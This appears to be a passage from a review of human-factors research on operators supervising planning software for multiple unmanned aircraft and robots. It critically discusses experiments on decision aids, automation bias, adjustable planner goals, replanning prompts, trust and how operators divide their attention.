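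An operator who drops an aircraft lowers the aspiration level, giving up on hitting every target to keep a good chance of hitting most of them. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that overloaded operators did better if they concentrated on fewer aircraft for short periods, but reported no statistical test of this. The participant who dropped an aircraft may have been less overloaded to begin with. The choice of aircraft also matters, because the most confusing one might have the most important targets.

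### Showing what a change would do

In their redesign, Cummings and colleagues removed the dimming and the recommendations. They wanted operators to see the consequences of a delay before requesting it, so they added a small diagram, called StarVis, for each aircraft. If the aircraft has no problems in the next 15 minutes, the diagram is a plain grey rectangle. Triangles grow out of its left half for targets the aircraft will reach late, and out of its right half for conflicts. A triangle's position shows the priority of the targets, and its height shows how many there are.

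When the operator ticks a box next to a target, yellow triangles show the problems that would exist if the request succeeded. In one example, delaying a medium-priority target would remove one low-priority conflict but make the aircraft late for a high-priority target. Seeing this would give the operator a good reason to leave the schedule alone.

The researchers built two versions of the diagram. The local version showed how a delay would affect the aircraft concerned. The quasi-global version showed how it would affect all four aircraft and let the operator combine several delays. Neither version worked out a complete new schedule.

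Fifteen people took part in the new experiment, an average of five for each version and five for a timeline without the diagrams. They flew the same quiet and busy missions as before. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) reports that the display significantly affected the scores (F(2, 12) = 9.9, *p* = 0.003).

| Displays compared | Result | *p* |
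|---|---|---|
| Local and timeline only | Local scored higher | 0.009 |
| Local and quasi-global | Local scored higher | 0.004 |
| Quasi-global and timeline only | No significant difference | 0.903 |

This is stronger evidence against the level 4 aid than the first experiment gave, although the groups were still small. The local group also kept its situation awareness in the busier mission, while the other groups' fell sharply. Situation awareness is how well people perceive and understand what is happening and predict what will happen next. The researchers judged it partly from missed targets and flights into threat areas, which also lowered the score, so the situation awareness result is not independent evidence.

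With the quasi-global version, ticking one box could change the diagrams for all four aircraft, so operators had to study them all to judge a single delay. People using it switched boxes on and off about 18 times on average, versus about 9 for people using the local version. Cummings and colleagues concluded that the local version gave people just enough information to make a satisficing decision.

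The local version may have worked well because it left out little that mattered in this simulator. It showed how a delay at one target could make the same aircraft late for its next ones. It left out the effects on other aircraft, but these were conflicts, which were less serious. The missing information could matter much more if two aircraft had to strike together. Cummings and colleagues warn that displays of this kind could lead to poor decisions in situations that break the displays' assumptions.

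Participants who requested more delays again scored lower (*r* = −0.581, *p* = 0.001), but the scoring formula in this experiment deducted points for excessive requests, which would produce some of that correlation. The number of requests did not differ significantly between the displays. Users of the local version still scored higher after the researchers accounted for requests, so asking for fewer delays does not fully explain their higher scores. Participants who fixed more late arrivals also tended to score higher (*r* = 0.560, *p* = 0.002).

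This suggested a simpler display that left out conflicts. Cummings and Brzezinski describe a later test of such a display, a bar chart of late arrivals called BarVis. They say the local StarVis still gave better results, but they don't report the figures. Conflict information was apparently useful as long as it did not dominate the screen.

### Letting the computer fire

In the original experiment, the level 6 aid had the best overall results. Because it fired the weapons itself, the operator had more time to watch the mission. But a chat message, accompanied by a sound, would sometimes remove a target from the list, and the operator then had to prevent the attack.

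The 12 participants attacked eight targets that they should have spared, seven of them in the busier mission. The difference between the missions was significant (*p* = 0.034). People with the level 6 aid made more of these errors than people with the coloured timeline or the level 4 aid. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, because participants seemed content to let the computer fire without checking the updated list. They cite Cummings (2004), which described the same bias in other time-critical military work.

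The evidence for automation bias here is weak. The difference between the four aids was far from significant (*p* = 0.878). People with the table of times, who did all the firing themselves, made the most errors, so something other than trust in the computer must also have caused errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these people were overworked, or had settled into a routine for scanning the screens and were acting automatically.

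Users of the level 6 aid also intervened, correctly cancelling arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box five times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, and so were reluctant to interfere with it.

An operator could also have learned to trust the computer from its record. Each mission had 19 targets, and the target list removed at most about three. An operator who let every attack go ahead would have been right roughly five times out of six.

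### A route on the screen before the pilot looks

A larger experiment with airline pilots gives a closer view of how a suggestion affects a decision. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots four problems in which bad weather lay across the planned route. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning aid:

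- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- With the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that respected them, much as users of GraMAD set limits and asked for a path.
- With the automatic version, pilots had all these tools, but the computer had already suggested a route when they first saw the problem.

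In the third problem, the researchers deliberately chose weather that made the automatic suggestion poor. The computer treated the forecast as certain and recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was more sensible because the storms could have grown and merged.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Examined routes on both sides in detail |
|---|---|---|
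| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test gives about a 30 per cent chance of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally good. The automatic and on-request versions differed by only one pilot, so the experiment provides little evidence that an early suggestion is worse than one the pilot asks for.

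The study provides better evidence on how pilots come to accept a poor suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version also worked out an alternative, so Layton and colleagues reject the idea that they accepted the suggestion blindly. Several looked at the western route and rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then returned to the eastern route without considering how the storms next to it might develop. One pilot said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

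Drawing a route by hand didn't guarantee a good choice. One pilot with the sketching version arrived at the same poor eastern route by choosing each leg separately, and never compared it with a western one. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storm, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

Sketching made pilots think about the forecast in the first problem. They had to zoom in on the point where the next leg would pass close to the storm to build a route around it, and many then asked what would happen if the storm moved. Six of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose a route that stayed further away. With each of the other versions, nine of the ten pilots accepted the computer's closer route, compared with two in the sketching group (*p* < 0.004). All of these routes were acceptable, so the computer's advice did no harm in this problem.

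The computer's suggestions helped in the second problem. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group flew south of a storm, where headwinds added about 8 minutes to the flight and 3 per cent to fuel use. Some had not looked at the winds. Only one pilot in the on-request group and none in the automatic group chose this route (*p* < 0.044).

Every pilot solved the problems in the same order, so those with the automatic version had seen two good suggestions before the poor one and had some reason to trust the computer by then. In other settings, experience does not prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained pilots.

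### When is a check good enough?

An operator who satisfices on the outcome accepts a plan that meets the mission's goals even though a better one may exist, and loses only what the better plan would have added. An operator who satisfices on the checking decides they have looked hard enough for reasons to reject the plan. This can do much more harm, because a plan that passes a quick check may not meet the goals at all.

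The pilots who chose the eastern route held the western route to a strict standard, rejecting it for moderate turbulence, so their standards were not necessarily low. But they didn't consider how the eastern route would turn out if the forecast was wrong. Simon's original rule requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, so a pilot following it would have rejected the eastern route after considering that the storms might merge.

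A pilot's final choice does not always show how carefully the pilot checked it. In the last of Layton and colleagues' problems, going north of a storm saved 3 minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel compared with going south, but the storm was moving slowly north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. One pilot who went north had noticed the storm's direction and decided that either way would be safe enough, but someone who never looked at the forecast could have chosen the same route.

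No operator has time to check everything, so it is sensible to satisfice by skipping some checks. Suppose that one in 20 of the computer's actions is wrong and that a check takes 10 seconds and always finds the error. If an error wastes 30 seconds of flying to photograph the wrong building, skipping the check loses 1.5 seconds on average and saves 10. If the error is an attack on friendly troops, the check is easily worth 10 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that a computer should be set to release weapons unless the operator objects, but think that high automation may suit reconnaissance.

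Telling operators to accept the first workable schedule could have helped the people who kept requesting delays in MAUVE, but it could also have made more pilots accept the eastern route. An aid that makes checking easier partly avoids this trade-off. The local StarVis made it easier to check a single delay, since an operator could tick a box and see whether an aircraft would now be late.

Layton and colleagues propose that a flight-planning computer warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold such routes. They also suggest that it offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. But they caution that pilots might then consider only the suggested routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the suggestions was poor.

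## Can operators tell the planner what matters during a mission?

Researchers at MIT gave operators controls similar to GraMAD's, but for a planner whose vehicles were already out searching for targets. They used OPS-USERS, a simulator whose displays have also been used to control small real air and ground vehicles. For example, an operator could tell the planner to concentrate on searching the area, then five minutes later switch its focus to the targets already found.

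### Vehicles that bid for tasks

The OPS-USERS team has a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed aircraft. They search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The operator classifies each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, gives it a high, medium or low priority, and approves every weapon launch. The operator can also mark part of the map as a search task, but cannot choose which vehicle goes there. As Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, the operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles assign and schedule those tasks among themselves.

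The vehicles divide the tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a kind of auction with two alternating phases. In the first phase, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward. Its bid for each task is the amount that task would add to its plan's score. In the second phase, the vehicles compare bids with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The phases repeat until the assignments stop changing.

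Suppose two aircraft bid for target 1, which would add 10 points to the first aircraft's plan and 7 to the second's. The first aircraft gets it. The second had also bid for target 2, which lies on the way to target 1. Now that the second aircraft is no longer going to target 1, target 2 may be worth less to it, so it has to calculate a new bid.

The vehicles divide the tasks by exchanging bids and don't need to know each other's positions. As long as messages can get from any vehicle to any other, the algorithm always ends without giving two vehicles the same task, though its plan may not be the best possible. In the experiments, it could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. If the vehicles lose contact with the operator, they can carry on with the tasks the operator last approved.

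A vehicle with time to spare before its next task can use it to search. It chooses the path most likely to reveal new targets, but plans only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with path length. It may therefore keep searching nearby while a more promising area across the map goes unexplored. The operator can correct this by creating a search task in that area.

### Comparing schedules

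The operator approves new schedules on a screen called the schedule comparison tool, which shows three schedules as coloured shapes. The grey shape is the current schedule, the green one is the planner's latest proposal, and the blue one between them is a working copy that the operator can alter. The upper part of each shape is a grid that shows how much of the map the vehicles would search. The lower part is a ladder that shows what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. A better schedule fills more of its shape with colour, so the operator can compare schedules without reading numbers.

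To ask a "what if" question, the operator drags a task that has no vehicle into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner tries to build a schedule that includes it, and the blue shape changes to show the result. If there is not enough time or fuel, or more important tasks take up all the vehicles, the task pops back out. The operator can then accept the new schedule or keep the current one. Like the StarVis diagrams, this shows the effect of a change before the operator commits to it, but here the computer also builds a complete new schedule.

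The planner generates new schedules throughout the mission. When one scores at least 5 per cent higher than the current schedule, a button on the map turns green and flashes, and the operator hears an alert. The operator can also open the comparison screen without waiting for an alert.

In effect, the system treats the current schedule as good enough until the planner finds one that scores 5 per cent higher. This spares the operator many trivial decisions, but the score depends on the planner's objective function. If that function leaves out something the operator cares about, the system may alert them to a schedule that is no better for their purposes and fail to alert them to one they would much prefer. Cummings and colleagues add that a planner ranks one plan above another even when its score is only 1 per cent higher, although the mission's stakeholders may find both equally satisfactory.

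### One goal or several

In an early experiment with OPS-USERS, the planner frustrated about 35 per cent of participants. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do" (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*). One remedy was to let operators change the priorities, which Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested with 30 participants, mostly students, in three groups of ten (*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*).

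The first group had a fixed objective function, which gave higher scores to schedules that included more tasks, especially high-priority ones, and let vehicles reach them quickly. The second group could select one of five goals at a time, and the third could select any combination. The goals were to cover as much area as possible, carry out the operator's own search tasks, track known targets, destroy hostile targets and save fuel.

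Goals had a weight of 1.0 if the operator selected them and 0.05 if not. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission. Three invented schedules show why it matters whether an operator can select two goals at once. Each is scored from 0 to 100 on coverage and tracking, and all three do equally well on the other goals.

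| Schedule | Coverage | Tracking | Score, coverage selected | Score, tracking selected | Score, both selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 20 | **91.0** | 24.5 | 110 |
| L | 75 | 70 | 78.5 | 73.8 | **145** |
| M | 20 | 90 | 24.5 | **91.0** | 110 |

An operator who wants both good coverage and good tracking would probably choose L. With only one goal selected, the planner recommends K or M, and the operator can switch between the two without ever seeing L.

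Clare and colleagues gave operators on/off switches instead of sliders because of anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People who estimate a number by adjusting a starting value usually adjust it too little. If a slider starts at 0.5 and the operator's wishes correspond to a weight of 0.9, the operator might stop at 0.7, which isn't possible with a switch because it has no intermediate positions.

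The switches remove this problem for operators, but the designers still had to choose the values 1.0 and 0.05, which they did after pilot tests. Operators also can't use the switches to rank goals. In one mission, participants were ordered to track all targets closely, with fuel as the second priority and destroying hostile targets as the third. An operator who selected all three goals gave them equal weight, and one who selected only tracking gave almost no weight to fuel and none to destroying hostile targets. Clare and colleagues suggest that future versions could let operators rank the goals or rate each as high, medium or low.

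### Confidence without better results

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. The orders stayed the same throughout the standard mission, while new orders arrived every five minutes in the changing mission, first to search widely, then to search two particular areas, then to track, and finally to destroy all hostile targets. The table gives the group averages from Clare's 2010 thesis, with the standard mission first and the changing mission second. The *p*-values compare all three groups across both missions.

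| Measure | Fixed function | One goal | Any combination | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered (%) | 61 / 60 | 62 / 61 | 64 / 63 | 0.712 |
| Targets found (%) | 72 / 90 | 87 / 91 | 84 / 89 | 0.165 |
| Questions answered correctly (%) | 80 / 70 | 75 / 85 | 95 / 95 | 0.046 |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified (%) | 40 / 47 | 63 / 77 | 65 / 90 | 0.006 |
| Own performance, rated 1 to 5 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 | < 0.001 |
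| Own confidence, rated 1 to 5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 0.002 |

Overall mission performance, tracking time and the number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ significantly between the groups. The one sizeable gap was in the standard mission, where the fixed group found the fewest targets. If adjustable goals help mainly when orders change, one would expect the opposite. With ten people per group, another experiment would be needed to find out whether the gap is real.

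To measure situation awareness, Clare and colleagues asked participants questions about the mission by text message and had them reclassify unknown targets when intelligence came in. People who could combine goals did best on both measures. On the questions, they did significantly better than the fixed group (*p* = 0.013) and marginally better than the group limited to one goal (*p* = 0.057). The researchers suggest that choosing goals kept these operators more involved in the mission.

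The evidence for this is thin. The changing mission contained only two of these questions, so an average of 95 per cent means that ten people gave 19 correct answers out of 20. The fixed group gave 14 correct answers and the group with one goal gave 17. The statistical test also counted each person's two missions as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A fault in the interface may have affected the other measure. During the first half of the changing mission, participants were not allowed to destroy anything, but the fixed group could not tell the planner this. When the planner proposed an attack, they had to press a button that cancelled it but also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten did this at least once, and many never corrected the label, so Clare left the fixed group's attacks out of the analysis of that mission. The fault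 can't explain why the fixed group also reclassified the fewest targets in the standard mission.

Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the experiment. At the usual threshold, one or two of them would probably come out significant by chance. At a threshold that corrects for this, *p* < 0.0014, the differences in situation awareness are no longer significant, but people who could combine goals still rated themselves significantly higher than the fixed group did.

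The best-supported finding is therefore that people who could combine goals thought they had done better, even though their missions did not go measurably better. They may have been overconfident, or they may have done better in a way the researchers didn't measure. They were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules than the other groups were (*p* = 0.254), and one of them still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

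Adjusting the goals did not seem to add to workload. All three groups were busy about 40 to 45 per cent of the time. In the changing mission, both groups with adjustable goals answered the first text question in about 9 seconds, compared with 22 for the fixed group (*p* = 0.001). On the second question, only the group that could combine goals was significantly faster than the fixed group (*p* = 0.022). Response times to other prompts did not differ.

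When the orders were simply to find targets, the people limited to one goal found 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.9 for those who could combine goals and 5.8 for the fixed group (*p* = 0.02). But they changed goals an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for those who could combine goals (*p* < 0.001). Four of the ten people limited to one goal complained in writing about the restriction.

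Three people in the one-goal group also destroyed a hostile target before they had permission, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think so many changes created more opportunities for mistakes. That is plausible, but the difference between three of ten people in this group and none of ten in the combination group could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.21).

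Nobody knows whether participants chose better weights than the designers would have. Clare and colleagues leave open whether an operator's changes can achieve anything a well-chosen set of fixed weights could not. A comparison with a planner that switched its own weights whenever new orders arrived would help answer this.

### When operators use criteria of their own

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six participants planned a mission for several unmanned aircraft before it started. The participants already knew the value and risk of each target. Each computer search took 20 to 30 seconds, and participants had up to about 15 minutes for the whole plan. In some versions, they could adjust the weights on target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used.

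The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise mission time. By these two criteria, the best plans came from a version that did not let participants change the weights. But participants gave their highest rating to the version with the most control. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had also considered other things, including how much risk they would accept.

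The four schedules from the opening example show how this can happen. Schedule A takes 30 minutes at a risk of 8 per cent, and B takes 34 minutes at 5 per cent. If the instructions mention only time, an operator who chooses B scores four minutes worse than one who leaves the choice to the planner, even though the commander may have preferred B.

The operator who chose B was at fault if the commander had considered the risk and decided that speed was worth it, because the operator then put a personal preference above an instruction. But if the commander forgot to mention risk, the scoring was at fault, and the operator was penalised for noticing the omission. A researcher could tell these cases apart by showing the commander both plans and asking which is better, preferably without revealing which one the computer recommended.

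The score was at least part of the problem in Forest and colleagues' experiment, because a screen with a control for risk gives people good reason to think that risk matters, regardless of the instructions. But the participants' explanations don't prove that their plans were better, since people can also cite caution to excuse a poor plan. The experiment also had only six participants, which is too few to settle the question.

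In another MIT study, by Bruni and Cummings, people assigned missiles to targets by choosing and ranking the criteria for a search algorithm. They needed fewer steps than people who used a more manual method, but their results were not significantly different. They did not have to make any decisions within seconds. In all three experiments, control over the planner's criteria made the work easier or more agreeable without clearly raising the score.

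### How much can guidance add?

Cummings, How and colleagues report a much larger benefit from human guidance in general. In their experiment with OPS-USERS, people who worked with the planner found up to 50 per cent more targets than the planner found when an operator approved everything it proposed. The participants couldn't change the objective function, but they could add search tasks and alter schedules.

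Thirty-one participants each completed three 10-minute missions. A prompt to look at a new schedule appeared every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine people consistently followed these prompts. They did significantly better than the other 22, and the researchers used only their results. For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, accepting every schedule and never adding a search task.

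| Measure | Effect of the nine participants' guidance | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more | F(1, 24) = 17.8, *p* < 0.001 |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more | F(1, 24) = 13.3, *p* < 0.001 |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement | Not reported |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference | F(1, 24) = 0.001, *p* = 0.974 |

The pattern fits the planner's strengths and weaknesses. It searched only four waypoints ahead, while a person could see a large gap on the map and send a vehicle there. Tracking required quickly calculating where each target might have moved, and the planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time. Destroying a target followed a fixed routine once the operator had identified it as hostile.

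The advantage in area searched disappeared when prompts came every 120 seconds (*p* = 0.411). With fewer new schedules to carry out, the vehicles spent more spare time searching. The nine participants still found more than 20 per cent more targets at this interval. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were better at judging which areas the vehicles had missed and when to return to an area.

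The 50 per cent figure is the best result from a group that the researchers selected partly because it performed well, so a typical operator would probably add less. The comparison was also with only one person, whose 27 missions do not show how much other people's results would vary. Since this obedient operator neither changed schedules nor added search tasks, the experiment can't show which of these helped. A planner that looked further ahead might have closed some of the gap without human guidance.

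### Following the prompts

Nine of the 31 participants opened the comparison screen when the planner prompted them to, but changed about 30 per cent of its schedules. Cummings and colleagues call them "consenters" because they consented to the timing of the decision. The other 22 either mostly ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and used the vehicles less effectively. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better. People with negative attitudes to unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly.

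Participants weren't assigned to these groups, so the results don't prove that following prompts improves performance. People who were coping well may have had more time to answer them. Workload rose and performance fell when prompts came faster, so a planner can also prompt too often.

One possibility is to let operators choose how often the planner interrupts them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people had a dial that set the time between prompts. Everyone completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off.

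Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but their choices stayed close to the starting value. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120 (*p* < 0.001 for the effect of the starting value). A designer who offers a choice therefore still influences the outcome by setting the default. Clare and colleagues avoided sliders for goals because of very similar anchoring.

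The default also affected mission performance. People who started at 30 seconds found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time (both *p* < 0.001), and people who started at 45 seconds destroyed the largest number of hostile targets. Workload did not differ significantly between the starting values. The average interval at which people opened the comparison screen did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.466), so it is unclear how the default affected performance.

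The best interval between replanning prompts may depend on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. An operator whose orders change from "track" to "destroy" might therefore want to change how often the prompts appear, along with the weights.

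### Trust and intervention

Prompts determine when an operator looks at a new schedule, but how much the operator then changes it depends partly on trust. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) took the 60 missions from the earlier experiment with adjustable goals and compared the 11 that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least.

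In the high-coverage missions, operators created more search tasks (*p* < 0.001) and replanned more often (*p* = 0.003), but spent less time on each new schedule (*p* = 0.022). They were not significantly busier overall, but they were less satisfied with the planner's schedules (*p* = 0.007). Clare used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, and proposed that the better operators had realised early that the planner's search was short-sighted.

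Intervening a lot could also have lowered participants' satisfaction, since they rated it after the mission and may have discovered more of the planner's faults by intervening. Across all the missions, the link between satisfaction and area covered was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.064). When Clare grouped the missions by targets found instead, operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions.

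Clare built these ideas into a computer model, CHAS, which simulates an operator and a planner as a feedback loop. The operator sees, after some delay, how well the mission is going and compares it with what they expected. If the results are disappointing, trust gradually falls and the operator intervenes more. The interventions improve the search but also add workload, and an overloaded operator becomes less effective. Expectations change too, so an operator may eventually regard a mediocre search as normal.

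Those expectations work much like Simon's aspiration levels. Higher expectations seem to have helped in OPS-USERS, where the planner had a weakness that people could easily correct, but to have done harm in MAUVE, where the original timetable needed little improvement.

Clare tested the model's predictions in a new experiment. People who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers whom Clare encouraged to start with lower trust performed 10 per cent better than those encouraged to trust the planner more. This comparison does not show how either group would have performed without encouragement. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that gamers did well by cooperating with the planner, because an operator can answer every prompt quickly and still doubt what the planner proposes.

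### Plays and plain language

Operators don't naturally think in weights. Clare and colleagues cite a study by Hanson and others in which people planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought mainly about tactical objectives, not numerical optimisation. Miller and colleagues addressed this with Playbook, which groups the common tasks of semi-autonomous vehicles into "plays", as a sports team does, and lets the operator pick one from a set of templates.

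In OPS-USERS, one play might send two vehicles to search an area while the armed aircraft stays nearby without attacking. The operator would only have to name the play and mark the area. A play can give two vehicles a shared purpose without affecting the others, whereas the weights for coverage and tracking apply to the whole team. A play can also include a firm rule such as "do not attack", which a weight can only approximate unless the designers make a special case of it.

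The drawback of plays is that someone has to think of them in advance. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that Playbook worked in an experiment, but argue that a fixed set of plays may be too limited for complex, uncertain missions. Weights still apply in situations nobody has foreseen, as long as the planner's formula includes the quantities that matter. Operators could use plays for familiar situations and adjustable goals for the rest.

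Other interfaces use words instead of numbers. One for planning a robot's path has a palette of adverbs, and even people with no background in robotics found it gave them a lot of flexibility. A language model could let operators describe their goals in ordinary sentences. In the changing mission, orders arrived in plain English, and participants had to translate them into settings. Software that did this could save time, particularly for operators who are also identifying targets.

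A language model cannot make the planner act on distinctions that its formula cannot represent. If the operator types that tracking comes first, fuel second and attacks third, but the planner has only on/off switches, the ranking is lost however accurately the model interprets the sentence. "Do not destroy any hostiles" has to become a strict constraint, because translating it into a low weight could result in the same forbidden attacks that three participants carried out.

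The operator could catch such mistakes if the system displayed its interpretation and the resulting schedule before sending anything to the vehicles. But this gives a busy operator another thing to check, and an operator who expects the translation to be right may approve it without reading it. A fair test would therefore include some wrong translations and measure both how often operators notice them and how much time the language model saves.

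## Should the computer guide or dictate the operator's attention?

An operator can give the planner the right goals and still be looking at the wrong vehicle when another one needs help. An alarm can point that vehicle out, but if several alarms go off at once, the operator has to choose which to handle first. A computer can work out a good order, but its designers have to decide whether it should suggest that order or impose it.

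Suppose three robots get stuck one after another, and freeing them takes 60, 20 and 10 seconds.

| Order of service | Robots free after (seconds) | Total waiting (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| As they got stuck | 60, 80, 90 | 230 |
| Shortest repair first | 10, 30, 90 | 130 |

Shortest first gives the lowest total if the robots are equally important and no others get stuck. If the slow robot is twelve times as important as each of the others, the operator should free it first. Smith's rule, a standard result in scheduling theory, divides each job's importance by its length and puts the highest ratio first. The slow robot's ratio is 12/60, or 0.2, compared with 0.1 and 0.05 for the others. With deadlines and new arrivals, the problem is much harder, and no rule this simple is always right.

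### Blocks and deadlines

Tulga and Sheridan (1977), in *Modeling human decision making behavior in supervisory control*, compared people with a computer model that calculated the best order for all the tasks in view, took the first step, then recalculated. The model used dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequence from the best shorter ones, and estimated which tasks might appear soon. In preliminary trials, people performed much like the model, except that they skipped moves that required a quick change of strategy.

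The task was a simple game in which blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline, and the player removed them by holding a cursor level with one block at a time. Taller blocks were worth more, and a block that reached the deadline disappeared. Sheridan and Tulga's *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks* gives results for three players, who collected an average of 93 per cent of the available value under ordinary conditions. When the blocks moved two and a half times as fast, they still collected 89 per cent. When blocks arrived a third more often, their share fell to 80 per cent, but they collected slightly more in total. Halving the speed at which they could remove blocks cut their share to 65 per cent.

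The model did worse when it could not plan ahead. But when new blocks kept arriving, it sometimes did slightly better if it gave the later steps of its plan a little less weight than the next one. Suppose a block worth 2 points is about to disappear, and another worth 10 can wait just long enough for the player to do both. The best plan for these two blocks is to take the small one first, for 12 points in total. But if a new 10-point block with a short deadline appears in the meantime, the player has time for only one of the large blocks and still ends with 12. Giving later steps less weight makes the model more likely to take the large block first, which would have left time for the new one and earned 20. When all the blocks were visible from the start, the model did best when it gave every step full weight. Sheridan and Tulga concluded that a busy person who expects new tasks should mostly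 do the most important thing first.

These averages are rough because they come from only three players, but they suggest that people need little help setting priorities when the screen shows every task's value and deadline. A robot's operator usually has to work out those values and deadlines.

In later experiments with the same kind of game, as the load increased, people rated their own workload higher until they could no longer keep up, and then their ratings fell. Sheridan (1983), in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*, suggested that people cared less as their performance got worse. Some overloaded operators in MAUVE similarly gave up on an aircraft. A low workload rating can therefore mean either that an aid is helping or that the operator has stopped trying.

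### Too many robots in the building

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues studied the problem in a simulator called RESCU (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, 2011). The operator sends robots into an unmapped building to collect 22 tokens in eight minutes. The operator sets each robot's destination and can correct its route. When a robot reaches a token, the operator has to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stands in for examining a video image. The score is the number of tokens brought out minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

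Sixteen people each ran missions with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of tokens peaked at about six robots, while the number of lost robots kept rising, so scores were highest with four to six. *FleetScape* (2026), an exploratory study of a mixed-reality display with expert pilots, found that situation awareness declined beyond about 10 drones. The two studies used different tasks and displays, so the higher limit in *FleetScape* doesn't show that supervision has become easier.

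An operator with eight robots could have left two outside and scored as well as with six. Only three of the 16 operators held robots back. On average, operators sent more than six robots into the building in the first minute, then spent the last minute hurrying robots out without tokens, often too late. RESCU already alerted operators to robots that needed a destination, were ready to pick up a token or risked being left behind, but these alerts did not show how many robots to use.

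### Computing a policy

To find out what the operators should have done, Crandall and colleagues built a model with four parts, each estimated from recorded missions:

- Interaction impact describes how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, and how long that takes.
- Neglect impact describes how its state changes while the operator is busy elsewhere.
- Switching time is how long the operator takes to decide which robot to serve next.
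- The attention policy gives the probability that the operator will choose each robot in a given situation.

A simulation repeatedly chooses a robot according to the policy, adds the switching time, and updates that robot and all the neglected ones until the eight minutes are up. The researchers could then replace the operators' policy with another and see how the predicted score changed. Crandall and Cummings (2008) had earlier given some reason to trust this method in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. They built a model from one version of RESCU and found that it made reasonably good predictions for versions with different displays and more capable robots.

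A policy could change at every moment, so the researchers limited each policy to one ranking of robot states per minute. Robots making good progress always came last, which left four states to rank, such as waiting for a destination or needing a new route. Four states can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible policies over eight minutes. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for a policy that scored close to the best, but it was not guaranteed to find one.

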